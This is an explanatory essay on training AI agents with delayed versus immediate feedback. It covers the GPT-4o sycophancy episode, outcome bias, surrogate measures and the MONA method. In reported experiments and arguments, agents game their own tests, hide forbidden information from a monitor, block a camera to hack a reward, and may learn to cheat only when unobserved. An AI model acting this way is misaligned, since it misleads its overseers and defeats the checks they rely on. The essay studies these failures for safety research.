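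The restaurant and course results point the same way. Instant ratings raised satisfaction and lowered true utility, while simulated outcomes raised true utility.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to try two shopping assistants, both based on an 8-billion-parameter model. Each participant received a requirement, questioned one of the assistants and decided whether to buy a product. Participants rated the assistant immediately and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product, which gave a measure of regret.

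| | Assistant trained on instant ratings | Assistant trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected nothing else would have had no reason to prefer the better assistant.

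Training on instant ratings also hurt performance somewhat outside shopping. On a test of spotting invented facts in answers to questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 57 to 50 percent. When the model was trained with simulated outcomes instead, its accuracy was 58 percent.

These tasks suit hindsight unusually well because one checkable fact decides whether a purchase was good. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that processes with many stages would need a more elaborate simulation. A simulator for career advice, for example, couldn't look up the right answer in a table.

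### How user approval misled OpenAI

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down is often informative because it usually means something went wrong, but users can also favour answers that agree with them. The company believes this reward and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

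None of the checks before release measured sycophancy directly. Results looked good in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. The trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it largely measured the same kind of immediate approval that had been used in training. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the trial users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

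OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment, so the episode is weaker evidence about the cause than Liang and colleagues' experiments. But it shows that a large company can miss the problem in its checks. A year later, *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) states that RLHF systems still collect feedback at the time of the conversation and so learn to seek immediate approval.

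### Good decisions with bad luck

Seeing the outcome can also make an evaluator less fair. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to judge medical decisions. In one case, a physician decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a painful heart condition. A successful operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it.

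The students rated the decision from −3, for incorrect and inexcusable, to 3, for clearly correct. The average was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. The physician took the same risk in both versions, and the students knew how large it was. Baron and Hershey call this difference in ratings outcome bias. They asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count, and seven said no, but those seven showed the bias too.

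An experiment with money ruled out the explanation that the decision-maker had extra information, as the physician might have had about the patient. A man could take $200 or an 80 percent chance of $300, and a fair roulette wheel determined whether the gamble paid off. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They rated his decision to take the $200 at 9.3 if the gamble would have paid off and 15.1 if it would not have.

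In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the medical experiment with 692 people and found the same bias. The ratings for good and bad outcomes differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. The original students had rated both versions of each case, and many said they remembered and repeated their earlier answers. In the new study, different people rated the two versions.

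Hindsight bias is a separate error, in which people who know an outcome overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. It can make an unlucky decision seem careless.

Replacing people with language models may not help. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites a study in which knowing the outcome similarly shifted models' judgements of clinical timelines. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists a related fault, in which a model judging answers overlooks logical errors because the final result is correct.

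### When is an outcome fair evidence?

An outcome is useful evidence when the decision-maker knew something that the evaluator did not, and Baron and Hershey do not claim that evaluators should always ignore outcomes. In the surgery case, the students knew everything relevant that the physician knew, so they could learn only about luck from the death. The shopping assistant could see the product table and the customer could not, so the arrival of a 4K television showed that the assistant had made a false claim.

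This explains why hindsight helped in one set of experiments and misled people in the other. It also suggests that the simulated outcome shown to an evaluator should include the television's resolution, because the assistant could have reported it, but not a crash that destroys the delivery van, because nobody could have foreseen it.

An evaluator who can't separate luck from judgement in a single case can do so by averaging over many. The gamble for $300 is worth $240 on average, so someone who cares only about average winnings should prefer it to $200. Yet an evaluator who judges one choice by its result will call the gamble a mistake 20 percent of the time. Over 10 such choices, there is a 12 percent chance that someone who always gambles ends up with less than someone who always takes the $200. Over 100 choices, the chance is only 0.07 percent.

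Reinforcement learning relies on this averaging, but a company's decision to enter a new market may have no similar cases to average over. This lack of similar cases is one reason to consider forecasting systems as evaluators.

Averaging does not correct an error that affects every case in the same direction. If customers overrate a shopping assistant because they haven't opened the box yet, the average of a million ratings will still be too high.

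### What should the evaluator be asked?

*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seeing the rest of an attempt makes step scores more useful for training. The judge, JEV, is a model that answers a question with a choice or a probability instead of text. It scored every action of a 1.5-billion-parameter agent, and training added these scores to the usual GRPO advantage.

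Liu and colleagues varied JEV's input and the question it answered. With GRPO alone, the agent completed 72.8 percent of tasks in the household simulation ALFWorld and 56.8 percent in the online shop WebShop.

| What JEV saw | Question | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt up to the action | Will the task succeed? | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| Attempt up to the action | Did the action help? | 78.3% | 66.6% |
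| Whole attempt | Will the task succeed? | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Whole attempt | Did the action help? | 82.9% | 71.4% |

In ALFWorld, hindsight made training worse when JEV scored actions by whether the task would succeed. Once the whole attempt is visible, the answer is the same for every action in it. JEV scored actions that completed a subgoal only 0.05 higher than actions that changed nothing. The gap grew to 0.36 when JEV scored actions by whether they had helped.

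One task was to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. JEV scored opening the microwave at 0.20 before seeing what followed, and at 0.76 after seeing the whole attempt. Hindsight did less to correct the opposite error, which was scoring a useless step too high. The agent had first put the cold mug in the cabinet and had to take it out again, but JEV's score for that step fell only from 0.79 to 0.60.

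These attempts had at most 30 actions, and all their consequences appeared in the record. The GRPO figures also came from an earlier study, so the comparison among the four versions is more reliable than the gains over GRPO. Letting the evaluator see results is also risky on tasks where people can't follow the agent's strategy. In one experiment, reward hacking returned when approval was based on outcomes.

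### Early measures in place of late results

When the real result is years away, an evaluator can use an early measure that predicts it, which researchers call a surrogate. For example, doctors may use the size of a tumour in place of survival. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures into one prediction:

index(s, x) = E[ Y | S = s, X = x ]

Here Y is the late result, S is the set of early measures and X is what researchers knew about each person beforehand. The researchers learn this relationship from older records that include the late result. They then calculate the index for everyone in a new experiment and compare its average in the treated and control groups.

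Suppose smaller classes raise mathematics scores by four points and reading scores by two. In older records, the graduation rate is 0.5 percentage points higher for each extra point in mathematics and 0.3 percentage points higher for each extra point in reading. The predicted effect of smaller classes on the graduation rate is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points.

The prediction is valid only if the new experiment compares similar groups and the older relationship still holds in the new setting. It also needs the surrogacy condition:

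W ⊥ Y | S, X

W is the treatment, here the class size. The condition holds if, given a pupil's scores and background, knowing the class size doesn't help predict whether the pupil will graduate. It fails if smaller classes also teach persistence, which helps pupils graduate but doesn't appear in test scores. Researchers can't test the condition with these two datasets, because neither records both class size and graduation.

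In reinforcement learning terms, the index is a value estimate. The surrogacy condition rules out omitting the kind of information whose absence causes errors in TD learning when the network represents two different positions similarly.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme that followed people for nine years. They set aside the late results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them from early measures there and records from three other sites. Using only six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments, their estimate came close to the programme's measured long-term effect on employment. Its standard error was also 35 percent smaller than that of an estimate using the late results directly. An early estimate avoids much of the random variation in people's later lives, just as a TD update avoids the luck of later moves.

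One successful test doesn't show that the same six quarters would work for a different kind of programme. Athey and colleagues propose building a library of early measures that have matched late results in several studies.

### The heart drugs that improved the wrong measure

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows how badly a surrogate measure can fail. It tested the belief that suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack would prevent sudden death. The trial randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo and included only people whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the drugs worked by the early measure.

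NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3 percent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 percent). The summary in *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) attributes 43 deaths in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group to disturbed heart rhythm, which doctors had hoped the drugs would prevent. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* explains that researchers stopped a follow-up trial of a third drug, moricizine, early because too many patients died in their first two weeks on it.

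The drugs must have affected survival in some way, unknown to the investigators, that the extra heartbeats did not reflect. This violates the surrogacy condition. Recording more heartbeats would only have made doctors more confident in the wrong conclusion. Watching for other early signs would not have helped much either, because non-fatal problems such as fainting and heart failure were equally common in both groups. The trial revealed the harm because it randomised patients and counted deaths.

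### More code, but far fewer extra releases

In software development, an early measure of the benefit of AI tools got the direction right but exaggerated the size. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) reports that the tools raised developers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent.

The underlying study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), used data on more than 100,000 people to compare developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. Coding activity means commits, which are saved sets of changes to a program. The 180 percent figure includes agents that work unsupervised. The study did not calculate their effect on releases because they can't release software themselves. For the remaining tools, commits rose 140 percent and releases rose 30 percent,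 which is the fairer comparison.

The gains shrank at each stage of the work. Agents that work alongside a developer raised lines of code by 741 percent, proposed changes by 65 percent and releases by 20 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the continuing need for people to review, test and release the code. A manager who expected releases to rise as much as commits would have greatly overestimated the benefit.

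Releases are an early measure too, since a program is useful only if people use it. In four large app marketplaces, total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase, and a growing share of them failed to find even a modest audience. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them. The data can't yet distinguish between these explanations and don't cover software that companies build for their own use.

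## Does rewarding distant results teach strategies that people cannot check?

No one intended the heart drugs to mislead doctors. Training an agent on measured results adds a further danger, because it reinforces whatever raises the measurement, including plans that interfere with the measurement itself. If such a plan takes many steps, an evaluator may see every action and still not recognise the plan's purpose.

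AlphaGo showed that training on results can produce strategies that the best human players don't understand. This is welcome in Go, because the final count shows who won. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, that when the reward may be wrong, a strategy that nobody understands may be good in a way that people never discovered, or it may be bad and score well only because it leads to situations in which the reward no longer measures what its designers wanted. Developers can't assume that people will be able to tell which is true, or even notice that they need to ask.

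Farquhar and colleagues distinguish single-step reward hacking, where one undesired action earns a high score, from multi-step reward hacking, which requires at least two actions. A chatbot that flatters its user is committing a single-step hack, while an agent commits a multi-step hack if it switches off an alarm on Monday and on Tuesday does something the alarm would have revealed. Multi-step hacks are harder to catch because there are far more possible sequences than single actions, and because early actions can spoil the evidence people use to judge later ones.

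### Punishing only what an audit finds

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, has argued that developers could make this problem worse by trying to fix it. Suppose a company trains an AI to write software. It could judge the code by reading it and having the AI explain its choices, or by running it and measuring resource use and users' reactions in the first hour. Running the code is often the better test, especially when the AI is a more skilled programmer than the reviewer. But selecting for good measurements also selects for code that falsifies them, for instance by deleting complaints or altering logs.

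The company may discover some of this tampering months later, when it talks to users directly or notices that they have not come back. It will be tempted to label those cases as bad and train on them. The AI could then learn not to tamper, or it could learn to avoid only the tampering that the company would eventually discover. Avoiding discovery requires planning further ahead, so the company might end up with an AI that has long-term goals, even though it only wanted the AI to do short tasks. Christiano compares this to overfitting, in which a system does well on its training examples without learning the general rule. His "wild guess" was a 40 percent chance that tampering becomes a significant problem if developers keep using roughly the same methods.

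Late punishment may not help. Suppose that of 100 trained systems, 90 tamper in ways an audit reveals, five tamper in ways it never will, and five don't tamper. Discarding the 90 raises the share of honest systems from 5 to 50 percent, but it raises the share of undetectable tamperers by the same amount. The audit can't change the ratio between these two groups, because both pass. That ratio depends on which kind of system training tends to produce.

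One critic replied that AI systems would have to hide their tampering almost perfectly for this to happen. People would discover some of the damage, and the company using the AI would suffer much of the harm, as it does when an employee keeps false accounts, so it would have a strong reason to fix the cause. Another participant expected most of the harm to fall on the rest of society, as with climate change, and thought that companies would settle for any quick fix that stopped the visible failures.

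Christiano agreed that tampering would hurt profits, but he thought companies could stop each visible kind with a little more training, without removing the cause, and that competition would push them towards this approach if no easy technical solution existed. He also thought researchers could probably test whether a trained system refrains from tampering altogether or avoids only the kinds people have caught.

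Dragan and Popa reported a small example of this kind of selection in October 2026. Google had accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning, which made the model less likely to discuss shortcuts openly and more likely to take them without mentioning them. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

### Taking foresight from the evaluator instead of the results

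Farquhar and colleagues propose a training method called MONA, for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It removes the reward for setting up a later payoff. In situation s, ordinary RL trains an agent to choose the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + E[ γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + … ]

MONA trains it to choose the action that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward. The approval, r_A, is the evaluator's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Later rewards don't appear in the formula. Without r_A, using this formula would be the same as setting γ to 0.

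The change is easy to make. The training program cuts each recorded attempt into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward, and trains on every step as if it were a complete episode.

The evaluator can put a lot of work into the approval. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in a blog post also called *MONA*, suggest asking the agent to explain its action, running a large forecasting exercise, or spending thousands of hours researching the likely consequences. But the evaluator must not look at what the action led to. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, as long as each step looks useful to the evaluator in advance.

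MONA therefore differs from simply scoring every step. If the training program also passes later rewards back to earlier steps, the agent learns to take steps that look good and also set up a high score later. Some researchers once used "process supervision" to mean something like MONA. David Lindner, one of MONA's designers, said in a podcast interview that the term now usually means step scores whose sum the agent learns to maximise (Filan, 2025, *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*).

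The idea goes back to Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents, which choose the action an overseer would rate most highly instead of pursuing a goal of their own. In the discussion under the post, a co-author of the paper traced the idea to Christiano, partly through Jonathan Uesato, whose experiments on mathematics problems appeared earlier. The paper added a precise statement of the idea, an explanation of where its safety benefits come from, and a test of it.

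### What the agent has an incentive to influence

Farquhar and colleagues state the safety benefit as a theorem about influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what. An agent has a control incentive over something if its action can affect that thing and, through it, a reward used to choose that action.

When an ordinary RL agent takes action a_i, it has a control incentive over every later state and reward. The proof follows the arrows from the action to any later reward r_j:

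a_i → s_i → s_(i+1) → … → s_j → r_j

A MONA agent's action can affect the same later states, but later rewards do not count towards the choice of a_i. The agent has control incentives only over the next state, the immediate reward and the approval.

Even when the theorem holds, the agent has an incentive to manipulate the approval it receives, for example by making a bad action look promising. The theorem is also about the behavior that training rewards, and a trained network may behave differently. A model could learn goals from other parts of its training, or take the first step of a reward hack by accident because that step looked good.

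Developers can also train the agent on the rewards of the next few steps and use approval in place of later rewards. Counting rewards over more steps usually makes the agent more capable and multi-step hacks more likely, but not always. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that counts only the first reward takes the first path, which is better overall. An agent that counts two rewards takes the second path, because 9 is more than −9. An agent that counts all three takes the first path again, because 91 is more than −91. Farquhar and colleagues found no simple guarantee that rules out such cases.

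### Writing tests for one's own code

The experiments compared MONA with ordinary RL. In the two that used language models, both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether rewards from the second step affected what the agent learned about the first step.

In one of them, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The code's score was the share of those tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The tests' score counted for a tenth as much as the code's.

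Suppose, as a made-up example, that thorough tests score 0.9 and the agent's code then passes six out of ten, while trivial tests score 0.8 and the code passes them all. Without the length penalty, the total is 0.09 + 0.6 = 0.69 for the thorough tests and 0.08 + 1 = 1.08 for the trivial ones, so ordinary RL favours the trivial tests. MONA uses only the 0.09 or 0.08 when it trains the test-writing step, so it favours the thorough tests.

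After about 500 training steps, the agent trained with ordinary RL was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a program to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and wrote code that returned its input unchanged. Its measured scores were high, but it did badly on a separate set of good tests, where the MONA agent did better despite its lower measured scores. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times.

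Filan asked why a model trained with MONA would avoid trivial tests, since they are correct and should score as well as any others. Lindner answered that the model scoring the tests probably gave thorough ones higher scores, even though its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. He thought this was realistic, because a person would find ten identical tests odd. But the team never ran the experiment with a reward for correctness alone, so part of MONA's success here depends on an evaluator that could already score slightly better tests higher.

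### Loan decisions without nationality

In the second experiment, the agent summarised an invented loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to accept or reject the application. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while income and expenses predicted it 70 percent of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A separate model read each summary and penalised any reference to nationality.

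The agent trained with ordinary RL scored well above 0.4, because it learned to convey nationality in its summaries without the monitor detecting it. The MONA agent scored about 0.4. Both incurred almost no penalties, so the monitor's scores did not distinguish them. The researchers could tell the agents apart by changing only the nationality in each application. This greatly reduced the first agent's score and had no effect on the MONA agent's.

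In one run, the team accidentally reversed the penalty, so the agent earned more for using nationality in its summary. The agent trained with ordinary RL still conveyed nationality covertly and didn't mention it openly. Farquhar and colleagues think this is because the model tended not to mention nationality even before training. The penalty therefore doesn't seem to have caused the concealment, so the experiment is weak evidence for Christiano's claim that punishment selects for hiding. It is better evidence that a monitor can find almost nothing wrong while an agent uses forbidden information.

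The MONA agent's training did not reward it for including useful facts in its summaries. According to Lindner, it succeeded because the applications were short, with perhaps five to ten relevant facts, and the summaries had no length limit, so the model could repeat nearly everything. For longer documents, he would add approval for summaries that seem to contain all the relevant information.

### Blocking the camera

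The third experiment tested longer tasks in a much simpler setting, based on a 2015 thought experiment by Stuart Armstrong. An agent on a four-by-four grid can push two boxes towards a hole in the corner. It earns 1 point for each box that falls in and loses 0.01 points for each step. The designers want the agent to deliver only one box, and a camera ends the episode when it detects one falling in. But if the agent blocks the camera's view with a box, it can deliver both.

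Suppose an agent needs 10 steps to deliver one box and 20 steps to block the camera and deliver both. It then earns 0.90 for the intended behaviour and 1.80 for the hack, so if it counts all its future rewards, it will block the camera.

To set the approval for each action, Farquhar and colleagues first found the best policy for delivering a single box. An action's approval was the expected reward from following this policy afterwards. Blocking the camera brought no extra approval because the policy would never deliver a second box.

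With this approval and a horizon of one step, the agent delivered one box. As the researchers lengthened the horizon towards the full 50 steps, the agent began to block the camera, first from starting positions where doing so brought reward soonest. They then added random noise to the approval. An agent with a short horizon now often failed because it relied on inaccurate approval, and it needed a longer horizon to compensate. Some horizons still avoided both failure and hacking, and Lindner recalled this range as roughly five to 15 steps.

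Random noise is a mild kind of error, as Lindner acknowledged. An evaluator who consistently overrates the first step of some reward hack would do more damage than one whose errors are random, but the experiment did not test such an evaluator.

The researchers tested whether MONA works only by keeping agents from discovering the hack. They took an agent that always blocked the camera and trained it with MONA. It unlearned the hack and delivered one box instead, after about as many steps as a new agent needed to learn the task. MONA's incentives therefore matter even when an agent already knows the hack.

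A fourth experiment was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary RL to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. Under ordinary RL, the agents tried various ways of colluding but settled on honest bidding, so there was no reward hacking for MONA to prevent. They also settled on honest bidding under MONA.

### When approval depends on outcomes

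An evaluator could try to make approval more accurate by checking what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task. A frozen copy of the model, which did not learn during training, made a decision from each summary, and that decision's score became the summary's approval. The agent soon learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to use nationality, and the reward hacking returned. MONA had removed the agent's incentive to cooperate with its own later steps, but the new approval rewarded it for cooperating with the frozen model.

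Approval can depend on outcomes to different degrees. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways of constructing it, roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the evaluator decides on approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help the evaluator finish the task | Rules out plans that the evaluator could not carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The agent may make an action look more useful than it is |
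| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without revealing that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task in a simulator or in reality and uses the reward | The agent may steer the evaluator into completing a hack unknowingly |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | With a perfect simulator, the incentives are like those of ordinary RL |
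| Has the agent finish the task in reality and uses the reward | This is ordinary RL |

The test-writing and loan experiments used the second method, and the failed loan variant resembles the fourth. Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant, which learned from simulated purchases, belongs near the bottom of the table. Seeing outcomes helped there because the assistant was misleading the customer, which is a single-step hack. Farquhar and colleagues think it is safer for future superhuman systems to leave outcomes out of the approval and deal with single-step hacks in other ways.

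### The price in capability

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a move like AlphaGo's move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to learn with MONA, because the foresight behind it surprised human experts. Missing that one move would have mattered little, since KataGo rates several other moves in the position about as highly. But AlphaGo's strength came from many such choices, and losing all of them could make it a much weaker player.

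Filan, who follows computer Go, doubts that move 37 is a good example of a strategy people cannot check. Lee Sedol thought hard about it instead of dismissing it, and a top player might have approved it if asked. But some commentators at first took the move for a slip. Filan thinks AI's new opening moves are harder for people to approve, because some make sense only after about ten more moves. Lindner suggested that a team of experts who debated each move could probably approve many that none of them would have found.

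A theorem in the paper supports the view that a MONA agent can surpass its evaluator. Suppose the approval for each action equals the true value of the situation it leads to, given that a certain expert plays from there on. The MONA agent then does at least as well as the expert in every situation, because the expert's own choice is always among the actions the agent compares. For example, if the expert's role is filled by an amateur who wins 40 percent of games after his usual move and would win 45 percent after a move he never considers, the agent plays the move he never considers.

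However, the theorem requires the amateur's actual chances of winning, which may differ from his opinion of them. Playing many games to the end is the most direct way to measure those chances. This is harmless in Go, since nobody can fake the result. In the loan task, reward hacking returned when approval came from a frozen model's results, so the theorem is most useful in tasks like Go, where people need MONA least.

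MONA also does not prevent single-step reward hacking. In the coding experiment, agents sometimes wrote programs that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues discouraged this with the penalty on long code, and they argue that such tricks are usually easier to detect than multi-step ones. Sycophancy is also a single-step hack, so MONA would not have prevented the problem with GPT-4o.

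The length of a step therefore matters. Lindner recommends the longest step in which the model could not cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. For an agent that now works for a day before anyone evaluates the result, he suggests judging its approach after an hour. A 40-hour task would then need 40 judgements per attempt. Lindner expects approval to be expensive, probably costing more than MONA saves in computation.

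Farquhar and colleagues presented MONA as preparation for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking before it did serious harm and should try better monitoring first.

### Can approval avoid the faults of reward?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo criticised this family of methods in *Arguments against myopic training* (2020). One of his objections is that they place a burden on the evaluator. If an agent sends an email, an evaluator who must immediately score it has to predict its effect. In ordinary training, the evaluator can give the email a neutral score and reward the agent later, once the reply shows whether the email worked.

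Ngo also argued that approval can create the same bad incentives as reward. If an evaluator approves of actions that he expects to lead to more berries, the agent learns to take those actions, much as it would if he rewarded it for the berries themselves. If a plan leads to a result that he would wrongly admire, he will approve of every step towards it.

Defenders replied that small errors in a reward can make disastrous plans worthwhile, but small errors in approval seldom do. They cited an agent that learned to drive a racing boat in circles because this scored more points than finishing the race. A person judging each action would not have approved of this. Ngo answered that an evaluator who watched ordinary training just as carefully could notice the same behaviour and correct the reward.

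The main disagreement was over whether people can judge an action without predicting its consequences and rating them. If they can't, approval is reward with an extra step in which they may make mistakes. Ngo thought this was likely for agents that find new strategies. Defenders hoped that evaluators could be made more capable than the agent, perhaps by giving them AI assistance. Both sides agreed that an agent trained on immediate scores may still think about the distant future. MONA does not prevent this, and only stops later rewards from reinforcing it.

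Filan raised a version of Ngo's second objection with Lindner. In his example, an AI writes the first paragraph of a book, and the evaluator approves because he imagines the finished book selling well. He doesn't realise that it would sell well because it is effective propaganda for AI. Lindner agreed that such a plan could earn the highest approval, but thought training was unlikely to find it, because the early steps of a reward hack usually look strange or useless.

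Filan concluded that the most dangerous evaluator is one who foresees the high reward but not how the agent will get it. An evaluator who doesn't foresee the reward has no reason to approve of the first step, and one who understands the whole plan will reject it. Lindner thought people would rarely predict the reward without the method, but agreed that a prediction market could. This is a serious limitation, because people will want to use strong forecasting tools on exactly the tasks they find hard to judge.

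### Would it produce a useful agent?

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked in a comment on the post whether an agent trained this way would learn to impress its judges without getting anything done. Shah answered with the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. The evaluator might carelessly approve a click on the menu, but would then see the wrong page and approve going back. Shah expected the agent to be somewhat inefficient but not useless. He would also let the evaluator see the immediate result of each click, which seemed safe to him and would prevent many simple errors.

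Kokotajlo also asked why companies had not already adopted MONA if it worked. Shah doubted that AI companies were efficient enough to have already adopted every good idea. He added that MONA usually lowers the measured reward, and that there was little serious reward hacking to prevent at the time.

Another participant suggested that the evaluator could choose the actions itself. MONA's developers replied that the MONA agents improved during training in both language-model experiments. In the loan task, the agent and the monitor began as the same model, so the agent improved beyond its starting point without a stronger model's guidance. But it also learned from the correct loan decisions, so approval was not the only source of its improvement.

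### Does punishment teach an agent not to get caught?

Byrnes (2025), in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, makes an argument close to Christiano's but draws a stronger conclusion. Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on an agent's visible actions and their effects, as nearly all rewards now in use do. Such a reward can't distinguish punishing an agent for lying from punishing it for getting caught. Because no evaluator catches every violation, the rewards fit the rule "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" more consistently than "follow the rules". Byrnes concludes that a sufficiently capable agent will learn to break the rules when it can get away with it, and will pretend to cooperate until it can safely stop.

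Byrnes thinks setting traps would not solve this. If guards catch and punish a prisoner for several escape attempts, he learns which attempts fail but still wants to escape. He will walk out if a riot later leaves the gate open and unguarded.

MONA's approval is also behaviorist in this sense, since it depends on what the evaluator can see. But training does not reward a MONA agent for a violation that benefits it only in later steps. Byrnes rejects MONA mainly because he doubts that it can produce very capable agents, and he thinks similar features limit the damage from current training. RLHF usually optimises one response at a time, which led Lindner to call it "kind of MONA already".

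A reply to Byrnes accepts part of the argument but suggests that the conclusion should be closer to "this might happen" than to certain failure. That seems fair, because Byrnes shows that cheating when nobody is looking can score higher than honesty, but acknowledges that RL does not always find the highest-scoring policy. Byrnes also revised the post after publication to give less weight to a claim that training would move smoothly from minor faults to serious deception.

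However, one of Shah's reasons for not using MONA yet has weakened. By July 2025, as Byrnes pointed out, models trained on automatically checked results had often lied and cheated. He expects developers to give up the short-sighted features of current training as they try to make models more capable.

### Tests since the original paper

Farquhar and colleagues presented MONA at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, and most of the team then moved on to other projects. They had hoped to test it on realistic agents, but their early attempts to train language models on longer tasks failed even with ordinary RL. Lindner expected such training to be much easier by mid-2025.

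*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), an independent follow-up, rebuilds the camera experiment so that other researchers can run it easily. Heath reports that agents hacked the reward in 91.5 percent of cases under ordinary RL and 0 percent under MONA. These figures come from data that DeepMind released with the original paper, so they do not independently confirm the result.

Heath's new contribution is to replace perfect approval with learned approval. One model predicts the probability that an action belongs to the intended behaviour, another predicts the probability that it belongs to the hack, and the approval is the difference between the two probabilities. The best agent trained this way never hacked the reward, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent under perfect approval.

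That agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath attributes its failures to too little training. The absence of hacking is therefore weak evidence of safety, because an agent that can't yet deliver one box probably hasn't learned to block the camera and deliver two.

Filan proposed a more informative test: train a Go program using a strong amateur's judgement as its approval, and see how far it surpasses the amateur. Because Go games have a definite result, the test would measure exactly how much strength the program loses by being trained this way. Filan thought an enterprising graduate student could run it. Lindner welcomed the idea and added that such programs are no longer very hard to train, since open-source versions of AlphaGo exist.

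## Can a long task be judged without waiting for its end?

MONA depends on the evaluator's foresight, so it works badly when the evaluator can't tell where a step will lead. Researchers have proposed giving such evaluators AI assistants, having a trained forecaster predict the consequences, or training agents only on short tasks and relying on that training to generalize to longer ones.

### Assistants that help people evaluate

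Leike and colleagues describe recursive reward modelling as a chain of agents. People first train an agent on a task whose results they can judge unaided. That agent then helps them judge the results of a harder task, and they use these judgements to train the next agent.

Suppose someone wants an agent to write a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. These jobs are simpler than writing the novel, so people can train assistants to do them.

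The division of work must leave nothing out, because if no assistant checks whether the ending follows from the plot, training may push the ending in any direction. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose a division and another look for gaps.

They leave open whether mistakes build up along the chain. As a rough model, suppose each round of training adds errors to 2 percent of judgements, and each error inherited from the previous assistant causes m errors in the next one:

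e(k) = m · e(k−1) + 0.02

If m is 0.5, the error rate never exceeds 4 percent. If m is 1.5, it reaches 26 percent after five rounds.

Leike and colleagues also imagine an agent that writes research papers, with assistants reviewing them. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested such reviewers by planting 100 errors in 10 psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. All seven errors that they missed were made by deleting information. Litvak did not count false alarms, so these figures don't show how much time a person would waste checking them.

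Omissions are a particular problem for an evaluator who relies on assistants. A commenter on Carlsmith (2025), *Can we safely automate alignment research*, an essay on using AI to make AI safe, explained that a person can usually check an assistant's claim that a paper lacks a specific key idea, but has no easy way to check a claim that nothing is missing.

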